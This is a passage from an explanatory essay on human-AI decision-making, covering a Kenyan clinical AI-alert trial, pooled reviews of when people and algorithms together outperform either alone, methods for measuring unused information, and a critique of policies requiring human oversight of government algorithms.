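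Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the AI group had an estimated five or so fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more, so the trial doesn't show that patients benefited. The researchers had designed it to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was optimistic.

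The quality of the records improved again. Expert reviewers were more likely to consider the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the tool. But the trial found no improvement in prescribing for fever or malaria, or in the care of people with high blood pressure.

The small effect on patients could mean that the tool improved notes more than care, or that most patients would have recovered anyway. The control group may also have performed unusually well, because the trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network, and some officers in the group had probably already learned from the alerts.

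Officers also left much of the advice unused. A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Even if every case of full compliance was unjustified, about 65% of the other cases were too. The panel may have judged some of them too harshly, since an officer can see or hear something that isn't in the notes.

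Unlike the earlier study, which used coaching and rankings, the trial added no incentives to follow the alerts. This may be another reason the effect was small, but neither study randomly assigned coaching, so nobody knows how much difference coaching would have made.

An alert can also help by prompting someone to look again. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope while examining a baby. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch what she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The software couldn't hear the baby's heart, so the discovery depended on both her and the software. One case can't show how often this happens, but it resembles the Colorado meetings, where the score seems to have directed attention to facts that only people could assess.

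### What made overrides better or worse

People overrode algorithms most successfully when they had a specific fact that the algorithm lacked, such as a family's correct history. A manager's impression from an interview is much harder to check. People also need to find out when their private information is misleading, and the hiring managers had little chance to learn which of their impressions to trust because they generally didn't supervise the people they hired.

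Comparisons seem to have helped where people under-used good advice. Zara's managers responded when they saw their revenue figure next to a reference point, but not when they saw it alone. Penda's officers were often surprised by their ranking. Neither organisation relied on bonuses, and none of these studies tested a change in pay. Hoffman and colleagues suggest tying managers' pay more closely to performance, but their data can't show whether that would reduce bad exceptions.

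Ranking people by how often they leave an alert unresolved also creates a form of recommendation dependence, because going against the algorithm now worsens their ranking. It may tempt officers to reword their notes until the alert disappears. Because 92% of red alerts at Penda were reasonable, the pressure there probably did more good than harm. At the agency with the faulty scores, the same ranking would have penalised the call workers who noticed that something was wrong.

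## Pooled reviews and how to measure the pair

One hospital or one online game may not be typical, so researchers also combine the results of many studies. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did better than the person alone, but worse than whichever of them was better alone.

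To compare such different tasks, they divided each difference between average scores by the standard deviation of the scores. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, a result of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points. The average gain over the unaided person was 0.64. Against the better of the two, the pair did worse by 0.23, but this figure varied a great deal:

| Results included | Pair compared with the better of person and AI |
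|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other open-ended content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 |

The review by Hemmer and colleagues that McLaughlin and Spiess cite is broadly consistent with the average loss. The pair beat both its members in 16 of 53 articles, or about three in ten. A count doesn't show the size of each win, and an average can hide the wins altogether, so the two figures are more useful together.

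### Newer reviews

According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect when they looked only at studies from 2022–23, which gave some reason to think the losses were fading. But the loss reappeared in their follow-up on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, the pair did better than the unaided person by 0.53. Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the pair did worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.35. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the loss to 0.20.

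This follow-up excludes simple predictive models, so it adds little about bail scores or job tests. In both analyses, gains over the unaided person were larger in smaller experiments, which suggests that the published gains may be too high.

Reviews of professionals reach similar conclusions. Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield (2024), in *Effectiveness of AI-based decision support systems in work environment*, reviewed 44 articles on experts and concluded that a person and an AI together do best, and outperform either alone, when both perform at similarly high levels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians helped by a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone, though they call the evidence preliminary.

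HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* reproduces the abstract of another review, which covers 52 clinical studies. Full complementarity was rare, and junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made their own judgement first. That counts against routinely asking doctors for a first estimate, although Noti and Chen got good results using such estimates to decide when to give advice.

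### Choosing the comparison

Two tasks from a study in the 2024 review show how much the verdict depends on the comparison:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the birds, the pair is the best choice under any rule. With the hotel reviews, the best choice depends on whether the organisation may automate the decision. If a person must make it, the organisation can't use the tool alone, which is 73% accurate, and the tool is a clear success because it raises the person's accuracy from 55% to 69%. If the organisation may automate, keeping the person lowers accuracy by four percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the unaided person as the right baseline where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out automation.

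An organisation in that position should still measure the algorithm alone, because the four points show what it loses by its rule and how much a better display might recover. An organisation that is allowed to automate should consider a stricter baseline than the better of the two, which is to divide the cases between the algorithm and people. In the fact-checking experiment, dividing the cases did better than either full automation or leaving every decision to people.

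Comparing a pair only with its weaker member can make a design look better than it is. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) lists studies in which explaining the AI's predictions improved people's decisions. In all of them, the AI alone was significantly more accurate than the person alone or the pair, so automating the decisions would have worked better. The paper also reports new experiments with 1,626 people on three tasks. The pair was more accurate than either member alone in every version, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing only the AI's confidence.

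### Why it is hard to improve on a strong algorithm

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. Part of the pattern may be simple arithmetic, though. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort cases by whether the person, the AI and the final decision were right. If the final decision always follows the two when they agree, the pair beats both only if two conditions hold:

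- The person's correct overrides outnumber her mistaken ones. Otherwise the AI alone would do at least as well.
- She switches to the AI's answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Otherwise she would do at least as well alone.

In an invented example with 100 yes-or-no cases, a doctor is right on 70 and an algorithm on 80. They are both right on 60, only the doctor is right on 10, and only the algorithm is right on 20. If the doctor keeps her own answer in 80% of the cases where only she is right and in 25% of those where only the algorithm is right, she makes 8 good overrides and 5 bad ones, and the pair gets 83 right.

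Now the hospital buys an algorithm that is right on 95 cases. Only the doctor is right on 3, and only the algorithm is right on 28. If her habits stay the same, she makes between 2 and 3 good overrides and 7 bad ones, and the pair gets about 90 right. That is seven more than before, but the pair used to do better than the algorithm alone and now does worse. The doctor judges advice as well as she did before, but she has fewer of the algorithm's mistakes to catch and more correct advice that she might wrongly override.

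People's habits may also change for the worse. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a dominance trap, in which clinicians corrected the AI less when it outperformed them by a wide margin.

### What the averages leave out

These averages describe the systems that researchers happened to test. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and in most of the decision tasks the AI worked out a complete answer of its own. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The reviews are therefore good evidence about giving people a tool built to predict, but they provide little evidence about advice designed around what the person knows.

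Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, tested a tool of the second kind. They asked 144 people to classify 15 distorted photographs, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. About half the participants had an ordinary model, and the rest had a complementary one, trained to do well on images that people find hard. Each model was wrong on 4 of the 15 photographs, or 27%, and people alone were wrong on about 30%. Their error rate fell to 25% with the ordinary model and to 15% with the complementary one.

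Across the full set of test images, the complementary model was less accurate, with an error rate of 34% against 27%. A buyer who compared the two on a standard test would have chosen the wrong one. But the gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers picked the 15 photographs so that the models would be equally accurate and make different mistakes.

In their other experiment, they gave people private information instead. Participants estimated house prices with help from a model that had each house's size and location but no photograph. Participants who saw a photograph had an average error of about $148,000, compared with $163,000 for the model alone. For participants who didn't see one, any improvement over the model could be due to chance.

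Most experiments also give people little chance to learn when the AI is reliable. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses pooled studies and finds tentative evidence that results were better when participants learned how their decisions turned out. Explanations were associated with gains when people got this feedback and with losses when they didn't. These comparisons are between studies, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern. Feedback also didn't stop the fact-checkers from overriding the score too often, even though they saw the correct answer after every statement.

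### What an ideal user would achieve

When a pair disappoints, its accuracy doesn't reveal why. Perhaps nobody had the information needed to decide well, or perhaps someone had it and didn't use it. Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, separate these possibilities by calculating what an ideal user would achieve. This imaginary person knows exactly how the evidence relates to the outcome and always takes the action with the best expected result. Write R(V) for her expected payoff when she sees the information V. The value of adding a new piece of information, W, is then

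information gain = R(V and W) − R(V)

In the first hiring example, an ideal user with no information would reject all 200 applicants, at a cost of €2 million. With both the score and the interview, the cost falls to €1.29 million, so the two sources together are worth €710,000. A real manager who has both, but whose decisions cost the company €1.5 million, gains €500,000 of that value, or 70%.

To find out what she is failing to use, Guo and colleagues treat her decisions as a piece of information too. If she used the interview, her decisions should reflect it, and an ideal user who already knew those decisions would gain nothing from also seeing the interview. The table applies this test to three managers who all have both sources:

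| Whom the manager hires | Cost | Gain from adding the score to her decisions | Gain from adding the interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone scored 0.7 | €1.5 million | €0 | €210,000 |
| Everyone who interviews strongly | €1.5 million | €210,000 | €0 |
| Only those with both | €1.29 million | €0 | €0 |

The first two managers look identical if the company checks only their results. But the first is ignoring her interviews and the second is ignoring the algorithm, so they need opposite advice.

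The remaining €1.29 million comes from missing information, so no training or display will reduce it. The company would need a new source. Suppose it added a work test that was as informative as the interview and independent of both existing sources. An ideal user would then hire anyone who did well on at least two of the three, and the cost would fall by €210,000 to €1.08 million. Getting either of the first two managers to use the information she already has would save the same amount and may be much cheaper.

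Hemmer and colleagues use a more generous benchmark, the number of mistakes that would remain if the pair always picked whichever member was right. In the hiring example, the score and the interview each lead to 60 mistakes, but both are wrong on only 18 applicants, so by this benchmark the pair seems able to avoid 42 mistakes. No manager could do that, because when the two disagree, nothing in the file or the conversation shows which is right. Even the ideal user makes 60 mistakes, so a manager who did everything right would score poorly against this benchmark.

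Guo and colleagues applied their method to an experiment in which people judged whether videos were genuine or faked, first alone and then with a computer's prediction. They studied seven features of the videos, such as blurriness. Because some features are useful only in combination, they averaged each one's contribution over all the combinations it could join. Of the seven, a flickering face was the feature that people used worst and the computer used best. Seeing the prediction helped people use this feature somewhat better, but still much less well than the computer did. Guo and colleagues suggest explanations that direct people to such features, which is close to highlighting facts instead of giving a verdict.

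Many organisations lack the records this method needs. Someone has to write down what the manager saw, and the outcomes of rejected applicants remain unknown. The simpler test of whether people's unaided judgements add anything to the score doesn't require a record of what the manager saw. With many features and few cases, the calculated ideal may also reflect chance patterns that no user could rely on. And people shouldn't always use the information they currently ignore. For example, one of the seven features in the video study was whether someone with dark skin appeared.

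A formula can sometimes use information that people leave unused. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Combining diagnoses from people and AI models was more accurate than using either group's alone, because the two made different mistakes. But a combined diagnosis isn't advice to a doctor, who would still have to decide whether to accept it.

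### Whether people can oversee an algorithm

Governments often require a person to oversee an algorithm, assuming that the person will catch its mistakes. Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and argues that they have two flaws. The first is that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They defer to wrong recommendations, override right ones, and have trouble telling the two apart. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

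The second flaw follows from the first. If oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a faulty tool look safe without making it safer. An agency can adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have to defend, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the caseworker who signed the decision instead of the agency or the vendor. One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, partly because they were free to disregard it.

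The pooled results support Green only in part. They show that a person and an algorithm together usually do worse than the better of the two alone, but they don't measure how well an overseer catches serious mistakes, which is the overseer's job. Suppose an overseer corrects one wrongful removal of a child and adds three unnecessary home visits. She has lowered the system's accuracy, but most people would still want her there. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about radiology and bail, where rare mistakes can be extremely harmful.

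The strongest evidence against Green's argument comes from child-protection call workers, who were less likely to follow a score when a software fault had made it wrong. He acknowledges that they overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The case shows that people can sometimes oversee an algorithm, but it doesn't justify the policies he criticises. These workers could still look up the family's records, and a right to override the algorithm wouldn't by itself have given them that access.

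Green would instead make the institution responsible. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case. An agency could offer evidence like the call workers' record. It would have a harder time showing that oversight by the bail judges works, since most of them did worse than the algorithm.
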